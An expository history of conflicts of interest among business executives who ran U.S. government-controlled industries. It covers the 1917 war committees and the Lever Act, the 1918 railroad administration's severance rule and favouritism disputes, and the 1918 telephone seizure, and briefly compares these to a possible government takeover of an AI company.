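# Conflicts of interest when private executives manage government-controlled industry

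## Divided loyalty and the first federal rules, 1917

The United States government has several times taken over a private industry, or directed one closely, usually in wartime. To do so it needs people who can run trains, buy steel or allocate copper, and most of them work for the companies. Civil servants can seldom learn the business in the few weeks that a mobilization allows. The government has therefore borrowed executives from the industries it meant to control, and they have come with salaries, shares, careers and friendships in private business. A government that took control of a company developing advanced artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty, since few people outside such companies know how to run one.

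A conflict of interest exists when an official's private stake or duty could pull against the public duty of the post, whether or not the official gives way to it. The American Bar Association's model code, reprinted in Open Casebook's *History of Government Ethics*, sets a similar rule for lawyers. A lawyer has a conflict as soon as there is a "significant risk" that a duty to someone else, or a personal interest, will materially limit the work for a client, and nobody has to show that the client suffered. Divided loyalty is the wider problem of owing allegiance to two parties, and it can outlast any financial stake. A former vice-president who has sold every share may still want his old company to come out of the war in good shape.

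In *Crandon v. United States* (1990; text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court had to distinguish a conflict of interest from the abuse of one. Boeing had paid five executives a total of $485,000 as they left for federal posts in 1981 and 1982. Both sides agreed that all five had served competently and faithfully, and none had taken part in a procurement decision that affected Boeing. The government still sued, arguing that the payments themselves had created a conflict. It lost because the men had received the money before they became federal employees. But the Court agreed that where the ban on outside pay does apply, good faith, disclosure and exemplary service do not excuse a payment.

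### Five sources of conflict

Pay from the firm is the most direct source of divided loyalty. A company that keeps paying an official can also stop, and both sides know it even if neither mentions it. Justice Scalia, writing separately in *Crandon*, thought that a regular private salary carried the greatest risk of corruption, and pointed out that people commonly describe a corrupt official as on someone's payroll.

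Owning shares creates a conflict of interest even if no one at the company does anything. An official who owns stock in a copper producer gains when the government pays more for copper, or when a tax ruling or fuel allocation favours copper producers. The remedy is divestiture, which means selling or giving away the holdings.

An executive who resigns and sells his stock may still expect his old job back when the emergency ends, or a better one at a rival. The present federal conflict statute, as published by the CDC, covers the financial interest of any organization with which an official is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement about one. An unspoken hope of being hired is neither a negotiation nor an arrangement. Boeing and its five executives had made no promises to each other about their return, but nothing prevented it.

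Ties to colleagues and customers do not have to involve money. Someone who has bought steel for twenty years knows which mills deliver on time and whom he can trust. The government wants him for this knowledge, but because of it he also gives the mills he has dealt with a quicker hearing than he would give a newcomer.

Habits of thought are the hardest of the five to detect, because the person who has them has nothing to disclose. An executive who has spent his career in one trade may sincerely believe that its usual profit margin is fair, or that building new plants is reckless because they would stand idle in peacetime. He may be right, but he formed these opinions while working for a different employer, long before the government hired him to judge the matter.

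Severance means giving up one's office, directorship or employment in the private firm. It ends the first of these ties, the pay, and the government required it of the managers who ran the railroads in 1918. Managers can still keep their shares unless divestiture is also required, and no rule can remove the ties of friendship and training.

### Directing, seizing and owning

How much these stakes matter depends on what the government has done to the industry. In August 1917, Congress passed the Lever Act to control food and fuel for the length of the war (U.S. Congress, 1917). The act covers most of the range of government control, giving the President some powers that reached much further than others.

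Section 5 let the President require a licence from anyone who imported, manufactured, stored, mined or distributed the act's "necessaries", which were foods, feeds, fuels, fertilizer, and the equipment for producing them. Farmers, small retailers and common carriers were exempt. Licensees had to keep accounts in the prescribed form and open their premises to inspectors. If the President found a charge or profit unreasonable, he could order the licensee to drop it and could set a fair one. When a government directs an industry in this way, each company keeps its property, its managers, and its profits or losses, and its executives still answer to the shareholders. The government gives orders from outside, backed in this case by a fine of up to $5,000 or two years in prison, or both.

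Section 12 of the Lever Act let the President take over and operate a factory, packing house, oil pipeline or mine. This is a seizure, in which the government takes possession and control of a firm by its own order, usually temporarily, and owes the owners payment. The Act required the President to return the plant once its operation was no longer essential to national security or defense. The payment owed was just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property. The President set the amount. An owner who thought it too low received 75 percent of it and could sue for whatever more would make the total just.

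Ownership goes further still, because title passes to the government and no former owner expects the property back. Section 11 of the act let the government buy wheat, flour, meal, beans and potatoes, store them and sell them for cash. It did not let the government own a flour mill on the same terms.

When the government directs an industry, an executive there plainly represents his firm, and officials can treat him accordingly. His loyalties conflict when he also sits with the people who write the orders. In a seized plant, he works for the government, but the owners expect to get the plant back. He decides whether to spend on repairs or let the machinery wear, and he keeps the books on which the claim for compensation may rest. Under outright government ownership, the old owners have been paid and have left, but his former colleagues and possible future employers remain. Most of the American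 cases fall short of ownership and concern government-controlled industry, in which the government operates or directs the firms while private owners usually keep title.

### The committees of 1917

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 with a planning body that had hardly any power. Congress had provided for this body, the Council of National Defense, in an appropriations act the previous summer (Kaufman and Schweikart, 2022, *U.S. Mobilization for World War I*). The Council consisted of the secretaries of war, the Navy, the interior, agriculture, commerce and labor. An advisory commission of seven civilians did most of the work, and each member took charge of a segment of the economy.

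Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street investor, was responsible for raw materials. He drew up an elaborate plan under which business representatives formed "committees of the industries" and worked with the Council to coordinate the country's resources. This created a conflict of interest because the committees that advised on how much of a material the Army and Navy could get, from whom and at what price, consisted of people who sold it.

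The committees had no formal power to decide anything. The Council itself was only advisory, and the War and Navy Departments did the purchasing. According to Kaufman and Schweikart, the military bureaus guarded their authority and acted independently, whatever the coordinating bodies in Washington recommended. This limited the committees' usefulness, and it must also have limited the harm that a self-interested committee could do. Many of the ablest men also served only part-time. A part-time adviser had no need to leave his company, and he could advise the government and sell to it on the same day.

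The members received a dollar a year for this work and became known as "dollar-a-year men". Harlow's *Dollar-a-Year Man* describes merchants, manufacturers, bankers and professional men who took the token salary plus their necessary expenses. The arrangement made it plain that none of them had come to Washington for the federal pay, but it left open who was supporting them. A rich man could live on his own money, while a salaried executive with a family would usually have needed his company to keep paying him. Section 2 of the Lever Act did away with even the token salary by authorizing the President to accept anyone's services "without compensation", a phrase later officials abbreviated to WOC.

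The government reorganized this system in July 1917, for reasons that had little to do with conflicts of interest. The Council's General Munitions Board, meant to coordinate military buying, overlapped with other committees and nearly collapsed under the volume of war orders. The Council replaced it with the War Industries Board, which had five civilian members and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. The new Board had wide responsibilities but no executive power. Its first chairman, F. A. Scott, broke down under the strain, and its second, Daniel Willard, resigned because he believed the Board lacked authority.

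### The ban on outside pay

Congress had by then already legislated against private salaries for public officials, though not with industrialists in mind. Before the war, according to the majority opinion in *Crandon* as published on FindLaw, the federal Bureau of Education employed people at a nominal dollar a year while private organizations, including universities and the Rockefeller Foundation, paid their real salaries. Justice Scalia's opinion adds that apparently more than one agency did this. Senator Chamberlain of Oregon objected that these organizations seemed to him "inimical to the education of the youth of this country". He proposed an amendment to the appropriations bill, and a ban on the practice became law on March 3, 1917, a month before the United States declared war.

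The law bars a government official or employee from receiving "any salary in connection with his services" from any source other than the government. It also bars any person, association or corporation from contributing to or supplementing his salary for those services. Congress made one exception, for money from the treasury of a state, county or municipality. In 1922 an Attorney General explained that the purpose was to ensure that no official would "serve two masters to the prejudice of his unbiased devotion" to the country's interests.

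The act dealt with only one of the five sources of conflict, pay. An official could still hold any amount of stock and look forward to any job. Even the rule on pay depended heavily on how the phrase "in connection with" was read. Attorney General Robert Jackson applied the phrase in a 1940 opinion, reprinted by Open Casebook. The president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had described a Professor X, whom the Navy wanted as a consultant on protecting ships against magnetic mines. The professor could not afford to work at government rates, so MIT proposed to give him leave at a reduced salary, set so that he would lose nothing by serving. Jackson saw no legal objection, reasoning that the university would be paying the professor as its own employee on leave and not "in connection with" his work for the Navy.

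This reading is generous. Scalia remarked in *Crandon* that the university-paid consultants of 1940 were "almost the precise equivalent" of the foundation-paid employees of 1917, and he seems right. If leave with pay falls outside the ban, the Bureau of Education could have kept its staff by having the foundations call them employees on leave. A manufacturer could describe a vice-president it had lent to Washington the same way. The current statute exempts unpaid officials altogether.

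### Section 3 of the Lever Act

The rule Congress wrote in August 1917 fits the industry committees much more closely. Section 3 of the Lever Act applies to anyone acting as a "voluntary or paid agent or employee" of the United States, "including an advisory capacity", so it covers people who were paid only a dollar, or nothing. It also mentions committees that make recommendations to a "council, board, or commission", though it doesn't name any particular committee. The rest of the act deals with food and fuel, but Section 3 covers contracts and orders for work, services, supplies or "other property of any kind or character".

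Suppose the treasurer of a canning company sat on a committee that advised the Council of National Defense about canned vegetables. Section 3 forbade him to urge an Army purchasing officer to place an order with his company, even if he disclosed his position. He also had to stay out of awarding the contract, which lawyers now call recusal. The rule for advice to the Council was milder. He could join in recommending his own company if he first gave the Council a full written statement of every financial interest he had in the contract and in the firm. He had to disclose these interests even if he stayed silent while his colleagues made the recommendation, because the section also forbade him to "permit" the committee to make it without his disclosure.

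The rule covered members of firms, officers and stockholders of corporations, and anyone with an indirect interest in the profits. Congress set no minimum stake, so the plain words would include the holder of a single share. A willful violation could bring a fine of $10,000, five years in prison, or both, while hoarding food under the same act carried at most $5,000 and two years. An older section of the Criminal Code also stayed in force.

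Despite this severity, even a committee drawn wholly from one trade could file a disclosure for every member and comply without changing its membership or its advice. Congress did not require members to leave their companies or sell their holdings, and section 3 does not specifically address company salaries. The disclosures went to the body that received the recommendation, and the section did not require that body to publish them, seek a second opinion or reject the advice. The flat ban on soliciting was stronger because it kept an interested adviser away from the officer who signed the contract, putting a council or board between the seller and the buyer.

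The section also applied only if the adviser's own company was party to a contract with the United States. It did not cover an adviser who steered an order to a friend's firm in which he had no money. Many of a wartime agency's decisions involve no contract, and this mattered more after the spring of 1918, when President Wilson reorganized the War Industries Board and made Baruch its chairman. According to Kaufman and Schweikart, Baruch could then determine priorities, requisition supplies, commandeer plants and make purchases for the United States and the Allies. A separate committee within the Board handled prices. Of Baruch's powers, only purchasing falls squarely under section 3. A ruling that one private manufacturer should get its steel ahead of another involved no contract with the government, but it could be worth more than any single order.

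### What historians have made of the businessmen

Kaufman and Schweikart judge the Board highly effective. They also write that business believed it was benefiting from the new friendship with government, through contracts and favourable treatment. Both can be true, but neither establishes whether the men from industry served the public or their trades. Harlow attributes their service to the moral fervour that Wilson had inspired, as do the earliest accounts.

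Robert Cuff surveys those accounts in *A "Dollar-a-Year Man" in Government* (1967). Grosvenor Clarkson's *Industrial America in the World War*, long the standard study of the Board, praises the businessmen's patriotism, as do books by Benedict Crowell and Robert Wilson (1921) and by Albert Merritt (1920). Clarkson's account calls for some caution because he gathered part of his material by interviewing the men themselves. Harsher judgements came in the 1930s, when a Senate committee under Gerald Nye investigated the munitions trade. Rose Stein's *M-Day* (1936) reflects the committee's findings. But in 1965 Robert Himmelberg produced evidence of how tangled the businessmen's position had been and still concluded that they deserved their high reputation.

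Cuff belongs with the critical historians more because of the question he asks than because of how he judges the men. He writes, "They were, indeed, patriotic men", and complains that earlier writers had spent their effort on passing moral judgement. He wanted to know how the men understood their patriotic role and what values lay behind that understanding. This is a better question for studying conflicts of interest, because patriotic people can have them as easily as dishonest people. An executive who believes that his industry's way of doing things serves the country best will disclose his shares with a clear conscience, and the disclosure will not change his advice.

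Cuff studies George Peek, a farm-machinery executive who joined the War Industries Board at the end of 1917, and finds that business and government learned from each other. Peek's letters, which the article cites at length, also show how close he stayed to private business. He wrote to Frank Silloway, one of his regular correspondents, in December 1917 and was still writing to him in November 1918. One letter from December 1917 concerns a meeting where, according to *A “Dollar-a-Year Man” in Government*, Alexander Legge was "speaking on behalf of International Harvester Company". Section 3 had been law for four months by then, but it would have applied to such a meeting only if a government contract was under discussion.

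## Railroads, 1918: managers made to leave their companies

The businessmen on the committees of 1917 gave advice and kept their jobs. When the government took possession of the railroads at the end of that year, it needed people to run them every day. For almost five months it let the company presidents do this on its behalf. In May 1918 it relieved the presidents of this work, put a federal manager in charge of each important railroad, and made the managers give up their positions in the companies.

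William McAdoo, the Secretary of the Treasury, ran the system as Director General of Railroads and headed the new United States Railroad Administration. The country's railroads had 397,014 miles of track and about 1.7 million employees across 2,905 companies, according to his *Report to the President* (McAdoo, 1918). Private owners kept title to the lines.

### The presidents in charge

The railroads had first tried to coordinate themselves, as Michael Martorelli describes in Financial History (2024). A board of railway executives reduced congestion during the summer of 1917, but by early November more than 180,000 loaded cars again stood at the East Coast ports, while shippers elsewhere were short 148,000 empty cars. In late November the board ordered the companies to pool their locomotives, cars, terminals and tracks east of Chicago. A month later President Wilson took over the railroads.

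Wilson did not blame the executives, whose zeal and ability he praised in a statement reprinted in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919). He explained that running the lines as one system meant "a serious dislocation of earnings" at many points. If the quickest route for a trainload of coal lay over a rival's track, the company that gave up the coal lost the freight charge, and the executives' board had no power to make up the loss. Every executive on the board therefore had a conflict of interest, and some companies had already lost money by obeying the board.

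The government took possession of the railroads at noon on December 28, 1917. Wilson's proclamation allowed McAdoo to work through the companies' own boards, officers and employees, who were to keep running the lines "in the names of their respective companies" until he ordered otherwise. According to *PRR Chronology 1918* (2004), a day-by-day history of the Pennsylvania Railroad, an order of March 28 made each company's president its chief executive for the purposes of government control and ended the board's authority over operations. The president took orders on operations from McAdoo and answered to his directors for everything else.

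The railroad presidents kept looking after the owners while running the lines for the government. In January, seventy of them met at Grand Central Terminal in New York to draw up a demand that Congress limit the seizure to the length of the war. This was not improper, since protecting the stockholders was still part of their job.

Congress removed one cause of conflict in the Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918. The act allowed the government to guarantee each company a yearly sum of up to its average operating income for the three years ending June 30, 1917. Anything the railroad earned above its guarantee belonged to the United States. A company with a guarantee therefore received the same income whether it or a rival carried the coal. But the government would eventually give the railroads back, so the owners still cared about the condition of the track and engines, and about whether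 their customers would return.

### The removal of the presidents

McAdoo first required the people closest to him to cut ties with their companies. On March 10 he announced that his whole staff had resigned their posts with individual railroads. Robert Lovett, a former chairman of the Union Pacific, had just taken charge of the division that controlled spending on additions and improvements. He resigned as a director of the New York Central on March 13. On April 1 the Administration decided that all officials at the regional level and above should work only for the government. The company presidents, one level below, continued to work for both the government and their companies for another seven weeks.

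On May 20 the Administration summoned two railroad presidents, Samuel Rea of the Pennsylvania and Daniel Willard of the Baltimore & Ohio, to Washington. Walker Hines, McAdoo's assistant, told them that company presidents could not take part in running the railroads for the government. Rea protested that the existing managers had run the lines well beyond their 1916 or 1917 capacity. The decision surprised most of the presidents.

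McAdoo's official reason was that nobody could serve both the government and a company. *PRR Chronology 1918* also gives two other explanations. In his memoirs McAdoo accused Julius Kruttschnitt of the Southern Pacific, C. W. Huntington of the Virginian and others of insubordination and of sabotaging his efforts. Some also speculated that Rea was being punished because federal rate regulators disliked his leading part in asking for higher rates. The second explanation is only rumour. The first is McAdoo's side of the quarrel, but it is plausible because a president who thought an order would damage his company had a good reason to carry it out slowly.

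*Rail Presidents Removed*, a Utah newspaper report from the same month, reports that McAdoo planned to choose each road's new federal head from its own operating officers whenever possible, and that in many cases he might choose the road's president. Ralph Peters, for example, resigned as president of the Long Island Rail Road in June to become its federal manager. McAdoo wanted to safeguard the stockholders, keep each railroad distinct, and avoid disrupting its working organization.

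This concern for the stockholders is hard to reconcile with making managers leave their companies. If the new managers owed loyalty only to the government, stockholders had little reason to prefer a manager from their own railroad. McAdoo seems to have expected the managers' old attachments to reassure the owners, even though he made the managers give up their company positions.

Elisha Lee, the Pennsylvania's acting vice-president in charge of operations, became federal manager of its lines east of Pittsburgh. George Peck, another Pennsylvania vice-president, took the lines to the west. A. W. Thompson, a former vice-president of the Baltimore & Ohio, went to two other roads, the Cumberland Valley and the Western Maryland. On June 12, Lee resigned his company posts, effective June 1, and the Pennsylvania's directors appointed a committee to decide which officers and functions would go to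 the government and which would stay with the company. The company therefore had some say in who would run its lines for the government.

### From the Director General to the federal manager

McAdoo kept a small Washington staff, with divisions for operation, traffic, finance and purchases, capital spending, labor, and accounting. Seven regional directors served under him: A. H. Smith in New York, C. H. Markham in Philadelphia, N. D. Maher in Roanoke, B. L. Winchell in Atlanta, R. H. Aishton and Hale Holden in Chicago, and B. F. Bush in St. Louis. McAdoo described them all as railway executives "of experience and distinction" and gave them wide discretion.

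The regional directors supervised district directors, who supervised the federal managers, each in charge of an important railroad or a group of lesser ones. General managers ran the smaller divisions, and terminal managers ran the terminals at the main junctions and ports. An order about freight on the Pennsylvania's eastern lines could pass from McAdoo to Markham to Lee without reaching Rea or his board.

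Smith had been president of the New York Central, and his region contained that entire railroad, so he could directly help or harm his old company. Markham came from the Illinois Central. He first directed the southern railroads, but in the May reorganization McAdoo moved him to the new Allegheny region. There he spent the second half of 1918 supervising other companies' railroads, including the eastern lines of the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore & Ohio. Holden's region ran southwest from Chicago and Kansas City to the Pacific.

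Most federal managers were in Smith's position, because McAdoo had chosen them from the roads they ran. A December 1918 circular, printed by the United States Railroad Administration, shows what this involved when a station burned down. The federal manager decided whether to rebuild it, subject to the regional director's approval, and his staff then tried to agree with the company on the value of what had burned. A manager who had spent his career with the company was bargaining against his former colleagues with the government's money. But the government was protected even if he was too generous, because the regional director and two division heads in Washington also had to approve the figure, and Lovett's division had to approve any spending on additions or improvements.

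### The severance rule

McAdoo explained the rule in his report of September 3, 1918. "No man can serve two masters," he wrote, and the purpose of federal control was to win the war and serve the public, while company officers were properly concerned with corporate interests. He had therefore released the presidents and other company officers from all responsibility for running the trains. The regional directors, federal managers and general managers had to sever any ties to the railroad corporations "as either officers or directors." Many company officers took federal posts on these terms, and others chose to stay with their corporations.

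The officers who stayed with their companies were free to protect the owners, stockholders and creditors. The Pennsylvania kept about 189 corporate employees for this work, among them a treasurer, a comptroller, an engineer and a real estate agent. The Administration's standard contract with the companies, dated October 22, 1918, required each company to pay for such employees itself. The costs it assigned to the company included keeping the corporation in existence, negotiating with the government, and pursuing any "business controversy" with it.

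This division of labor is the best feature of the rule. Stockholders still had interests to protect after the government took the trains. Under the first arrangement, a railroad's president had to protect those interests while carrying out McAdoo's orders. Under the second, the federal manager no longer worked for the company, and someone else could openly represent its stockholders. The manager could then refuse his old company a favour without leaving its owners undefended.

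The rule also went well beyond the 1917 ban on outside pay, because McAdoo ended the company office as well as the company salary.

### Shares, pensions and jobs to return to

McAdoo's statement of the rule mentions offices and directorships. It does not mention shares, pensions or promises of re-employment.

The rule as McAdoo stated it did not require a manager to sell stock he had bought in his railroad over the years. Because the government guaranteed the railroad's income, he could not raise the dividend simply by attracting more traffic. But he could affect what the stock would be worth after government control ended, by replacing worn rails promptly or recommending a new yard that would be useful for decades. Section 3 of the Lever Act did little to address this conflict, because most of these decisions concerned repairs, routes and construction on a line the government was already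 operating and did not involve awarding a contract.

The standard contract guarded against one form of this problem by forbidding the Director General to buy locomotives or cars at a company's expense beyond what its own traffic required. This protected the company from paying for equipment the government wanted for other lines, but it did not prevent a manager from favoring his old railroad.

Under the contract, any money the Director General paid to maintain a company's pension fund, or its customary pension payments, counted as a railroad operating expense. This protected ordinary railroad workers, whose pensions might otherwise have lapsed because of the war. Federal managers were also long-serving railroad men, and neither the clause nor McAdoo's statement required them to give up pensions they had earned from their companies.

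The managers' strongest tie to their old companies was probably the prospect of returning. The Federal Control Act required the government to return the railroads within twenty-one months of the ratification of the peace treaty, so every manager knew that his old company would be hiring again within a few years. He could not easily take his experience to another industry. *PRR Chronology 1918* describes Smith as "loaned" to the Railroad Administration on June 1, when the New York Central elected William K. Vanderbilt Jr. president in his place. The word may be the compiler's own, and it does not prove that the company had promised to take Smith back.

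The Pennsylvania treated some government service as a temporary absence. In May it gave an engineer, Horace Booz, six months' leave to join the government's shipbuilding corporation, and in July it named him its corporate engineer. Another man, W. D. Wiggins, left the Railroad Administration in October 1918 to become the company's valuation engineer for its western lines. A company might have to deal with the government over valuations, which the standard contract listed with negotiations and disputes. Wiggins had moved from the government's side to the company's while the government was still running the trains. McAdoo's statement of the severance rule sets no waiting period for such a move.

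The Administration did write rules about other temptations. In November 1918 McAdoo announced that railroad officers and employees should no longer receive Christmas presents from shippers and suppliers. A general order restricted the political activity of everyone in the service, including attendance at party conventions as delegates. Under another order, the chief accounting officer of each railroad became its "Federal auditor" and, except in special cases, needed express permission to do any work for a railroad corporation. This was a sensible precaution, because the final settlement between the government and each company would depend on the accounts.

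The separation of managers from their companies may have been less complete in Washington than McAdoo announced in March. A circular of November 1, 1918, names a new treasurer for the Administration and identifies the outgoing acting treasurer, L. G. Scott, as "Comptroller of the Wabash Railway Company". If Scott held both positions at once, he was an exception to the announced resignations. But he may equally have left the Wabash and later returned to it.

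### What the government paid

McAdoo could require managers to leave their companies partly because he paid them real salaries rather than a token dollar a year. Regional directors received $40,000 to $50,000 a year from the railroads' revenues. Under private control the highest salaries had reached $100,000, and McAdoo acknowledged that many of his officials earned substantially less than they had before. He thought they should still be "justly remunerated". He also wanted to keep pay high enough for younger men to see railroading as a worthwhile career after the war, so he set federal salaries with private industry in mind.

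He claimed that the reorganization had saved money. His figures cover officers who earned $5,000 a year or more:

| | Officers, private control | Officers, federal control | Salaries, private control | Salaries, federal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual railroads | 2,325 | 1,925 | $21,320,187 | $15,062,998 |
| Regional and central staff | none | 136 | none | $1,642,300 |
| Total | 2,325 | 2,061 | $21,320,187 | $16,705,298 |

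McAdoo wrote that 1,925 officials were doing the work of 2,325, a reduction of 400, and that this saved $4,614,889 a year. His count of officials leaves out the 136 people on the regional and central staffs, although the savings figure accounts for their pay. Including them makes the reduction 264, or about 11 percent. The dollar saving is correct on his figures, but a good part of it came from lower salaries, as average pay fell from about $9,170 to about $8,100.

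Some of the saving also came from moving people to the railroad corporations' payrolls. McAdoo reported that he had cut legal expenses by about $1.5 million a year, partly by transferring the railroads' general counsel to the corporations. The corporations probably also took over the pay of presidents and other senior officers who stayed with them. This saved the government money, but the country was still supporting both these officers and those running the railroads for the government.

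McAdoo was assessing his own work in this report, seven months into the job and during the war. He took no salary as Director General. In November 1918 he resigned both his offices, citing inadequate pay and the drain on his savings from living in Washington.

McAdoo used a different arrangement for parcels and other express shipments. Under a contract approved in June 1918, a new private corporation, the American Railway Express Company, carried them as the government's agent. The company had its own president, directors and stockholders. It shared its income with the Director General, keeping a third of the next portion after certain fixed allowances and a quarter of anything beyond that. It had to report every officer's salary above $10,000, and if the Director General found one unreasonable, the excess did not count as a cost when the two sides divided the income. The government let these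 executives stay with their company, accepted that they would work for its stockholders, and tried to arrange the payments so that the public gained as well.

### The Pennsylvania's complaint against Smith

The most detailed charge of favouritism concerns Smith. In January 1918 McAdoo put him in charge of the northeast's railroads, including the Pennsylvania, the New York Central's main rival. According to *PRR Chronology 1918*, Smith drew his subordinates mainly from the New York Central and sent western freight over its lines instead of the Pennsylvania's. The New York Central's passenger train to Chicago, the 20th Century Limited, kept running while the government cut the Pennsylvania's Broadway Limited and other trains. The Pennsylvania deeply resented taking orders from its competitor's officers. The Broadway Limited never regained its prewar equality with the 20th Century Limited.

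Smith and McAdoo had an operational reason for the new freight routes. Traffic had congested the Pittsburgh district, through which the Pennsylvania's main line ran, and at the end of January a blizzard immobilized 7,930 freight cars on the Pennsylvania alone. McAdoo's September report defends the policy on the grounds that the more northerly lines would take the fast through freight from Chicago, leaving the lines around Pittsburgh free to distribute the heavy traffic that began there. A neutral railroad man might well have done the same. Because the chronology was compiled around the Pennsylvania's affairs, it covers that company's grievances more fully than the New York Central's.

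Smith was not a suitable person to choose the routes, even if they had an innocent explanation. He decided how much traffic would go to his own company at the expense of its main competitor, and nobody at the Pennsylvania could be expected to trust the decision. The guaranteed income protected the Pennsylvania from losing money that year, but it did not ensure that passengers would return to the Broadway Limited. Under the standard contract, the companies accepted their guaranteed compensation as full settlement of any damage from "the diversion" of their traffic. In September the New York Central, which had gained from the new routes, became the first large eastern railroad to accept the government's terms. The Pennsylvania's board gave its final approval on December 30.

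Smith also quarrelled with the Pennsylvania over a matter with no obvious connection to profit. In March he complained to the company's general superintendents that their division chiefs spent too little time out on the line and relied too heavily on written reports. Rea replied angrily that these men controlled as much track and tonnage as the general managers of smaller railroads. A New York Central superintendent looked after the movement of trains, while his counterpart on the Pennsylvania had much broader authority over a division. Smith apparently judged the Pennsylvania by what he had learned at the New York Central, and selling all his shares and resigning all his offices would not have changed that.

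Most of these disputes began before the severance rule took full effect, so they are better evidence of the need for a rule than of its failure. The date of Smith's departure is uncertain. The chronology lists him as a former president in March but as the New York Central's president on May 28. That day, while he was federal director for the region, he chaired a meeting of railroads about a new union station in Cleveland, a project he had suggested and the Van Sweringen brothers were promoting. The railroads at the meeting could hardly have known whether the government or the New York Central was making the proposal.

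The reorganization of June 1 brought the Pennsylvania some relief, mainly because it put the eastern lines under Markham, who according to the chronology had "no competitive grudge" against the company. The western lines remained under Smith until December 1, when the Administration put the Pennsylvania's whole system into Markham's region. The severance rule required Smith to leave the New York Central, but it mattered more to the Pennsylvania that someone from outside the rivalry decide between the two companies, and the rule did not require that.

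### Upkeep and the return of the railroads

The owners also feared that the government would wear out the railroads before returning them. Wilson promised at the start to keep them in as good repair, and as fully equipped, as when he took them over. The standard contract required the government to return the property with all repairs and additions, along with materials and supplies equal in quantity, quality and usefulness to those it had received. It had to pay for any shortage at the prices of the day.

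Improvements could also cause disputes, because the companies might have to pay for work they had not wanted. In September 1918 Rea protested against spending $1.6 million on electric headlights for locomotives. Under the contract, a company that expected to lose money on a new yard or extension had sixty days to object. It could not claim a loss merely because wartime prices had made the work expensive. The government could answer that a company using sound judgment would have built it anyway.

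The federal manager would often be the best witness on that point, because he had ordered or recommended the yard and knew what the company had planned before the war. But by the time anyone examined the claim, he might be working for the company again. The contract also weakened the government's position by having the company's own lawyers conduct lawsuits arising from the government's operation of the line after federal control ended. The Director General or the Attorney General could forbid a settlement and hire special counsel, but otherwise the government would again be relying on the company's employees.

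Rea also thought the guaranteed income was too low. The Pennsylvania would receive $53.6 million a year for its eastern lines, based on the three years before July 1917. He pointed out that improvements since then had greatly increased what the railroad could earn. The dispute was about the formula in the act, so even a completely loyal federal manager could not have prevented it.

The trains ran much better than in the winter of 1917. Financial History reported in 2024 that the railroads carried more than 6.4 million soldiers during the war and an average of 1.2 million tons of food a month. The shortage of 148,000 freight cars had become a small surplus a year later. McAdoo reported in September that the eastern lines no longer had an abnormal backlog of loaded cars.

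McAdoo's removal of the railroad presidents did little to clear the lines. The backlog in the northeast had already fallen from about 200,000 cars in January to 70,000 by mid-March, two months before the removals. The worst of the winter was over by then, and the government had been pooling equipment and ordering trains onto the clearest routes. The presidents helped to carry out these orders, whatever they privately thought of them. McAdoo may still have been right that some of them were obstructing him, but the freight figures do not show it.

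After the armistice, railroad managers, shippers and unions became less willing to accept the government's restrictions. McAdoo proposed keeping the railroads for another five years but found no support in Congress. The companies got them back on March 1, 1920, after twenty-six months of federal control. Martorelli judges the experiment reasonably successful but controversial. The government did not repeat it on this scale in the Second World War, and when the Army later seized railroads, it left their presidents in charge.

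## Telephones, railroads and steel: company presidents kept as government managers, 1918–1952

Two months after McAdoo removed the railroad presidents, the government took over the country's telephones and telegraphs but let the wire companies' executives run the lines for it and keep their company posts. The Army did much the same with the railroads in 1950, as did the Secretary of Commerce with the steel mills in 1952.

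### The telephone men on Burleson's board

Congress authorized the seizure of the telephone and telegraph lines on July 16, 1918, and the government took possession at midnight on July 31. Wilson put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge and let him work through the companies' own managers and directors. The fullest record is *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), a collection of papers that the staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) compiled while investigating the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). The staff's preface criticizes AT&T, but many of the papers are letters between the company's own officers.

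Burleson supervised the wires through a Wire Control Board, which consisted of himself, two Post Office officials and a member of the Tariff Commission. For five months the companies carried on much as before. In December he appointed an operating board of four men from the industry, which took over running the lines on January 1, 1919. Its chairman was Union Bethell, first vice-president of AT&T. F. A. Stevenson came from AT&T's long-distance department and G. M. Yorke from Western Union, the largest telegraph company. A. F. Adams dealt with the more than 8,000 independent telephone companies.

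AT&T's directors passed a resolution that "authorized and directed" Bethell and Stevenson to accept these posts. The directors also made Bethell the company's vice-president in charge of operation for as long as he served on the board. He therefore ran AT&T's long-distance lines as a company officer while supervising the whole industry, including AT&T's competitors, as a government official. A railroad executive in his position would have had to resign from his company.

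Bethell chose five AT&T men to help him run the Bell System, which comprised AT&T and its regional companies. They took charge of commercial affairs, plant and traffic, legal work, engineering and accounting, and held the corresponding positions at AT&T. According to the board's minutes, AT&T would pay their salaries and Bethell's under its contract with the government. Burleson later told the Treasury that the board members' pay came from their companies' operating revenues. Both accounts may be true, because the contract required Burleson to pay AT&T the 4.5 percent fee it had previously charged the regional companies for telephone instruments and advice. In either case, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the 1917 ban on outside pay unless the men were still working for AT&T.

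### Compensation and rates

Bethell's board did not set the telephone companies' compensation, because Burleson had accepted AT&T's proposal on October 5, 1918, ten weeks before he appointed the board. But Bethell had worked on the deal for AT&T. On October 4 AT&T's general counsel, N. T. Guernsey, sent him the resolutions by which the regional companies would join the proposal, including one drafted at Bethell's suggestion. By March 1919 Guernsey was running the legal department on Bethell's government staff.

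Under the contract, the government paid the Bell System about $65.1 million a year, enough to cover the interest on its debts and its average dividend of 1915–1917. The government also met the cost of new capital and set aside 5.72 percent of the plant's book value each year for depreciation. Hunt Chipley, who worked for the Bell company in Atlanta, called the contract "a distinct triumph" for Theodore Vail, AT&T's president. Chipley's company was in a dispute over telephone rates in Birmingham, Alabama, where it claimed depreciation of 5.75 percent and the city would allow not quite 4. A higher figure would justify higher rates, and Chipley could now show the state commission that the federal government had agreed to 5.72.

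Burleson defended the payments by calculating that his agreements gave the wire companies 93.82 percent of what they would have received under the formula Congress had set for the railroads. This is a good answer to the charge that he overpaid, but it does not address how the contract helped the companies in their disputes with the states.

Rates rose several times. In August 1918 Burleson introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for connecting a new telephone, which he cut to $3.50 for an ordinary line in December. He raised long-distance rates on December 13, the day he appointed the operating board, so the board cannot have recommended that increase. Six days later he told the board to survey rates and make recommendations, and local rates went up in March 1919. According to the FCC, he acted on the advice of the board and company officials, and the Bell companies had been seeking these increases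 state by state before federal control began.

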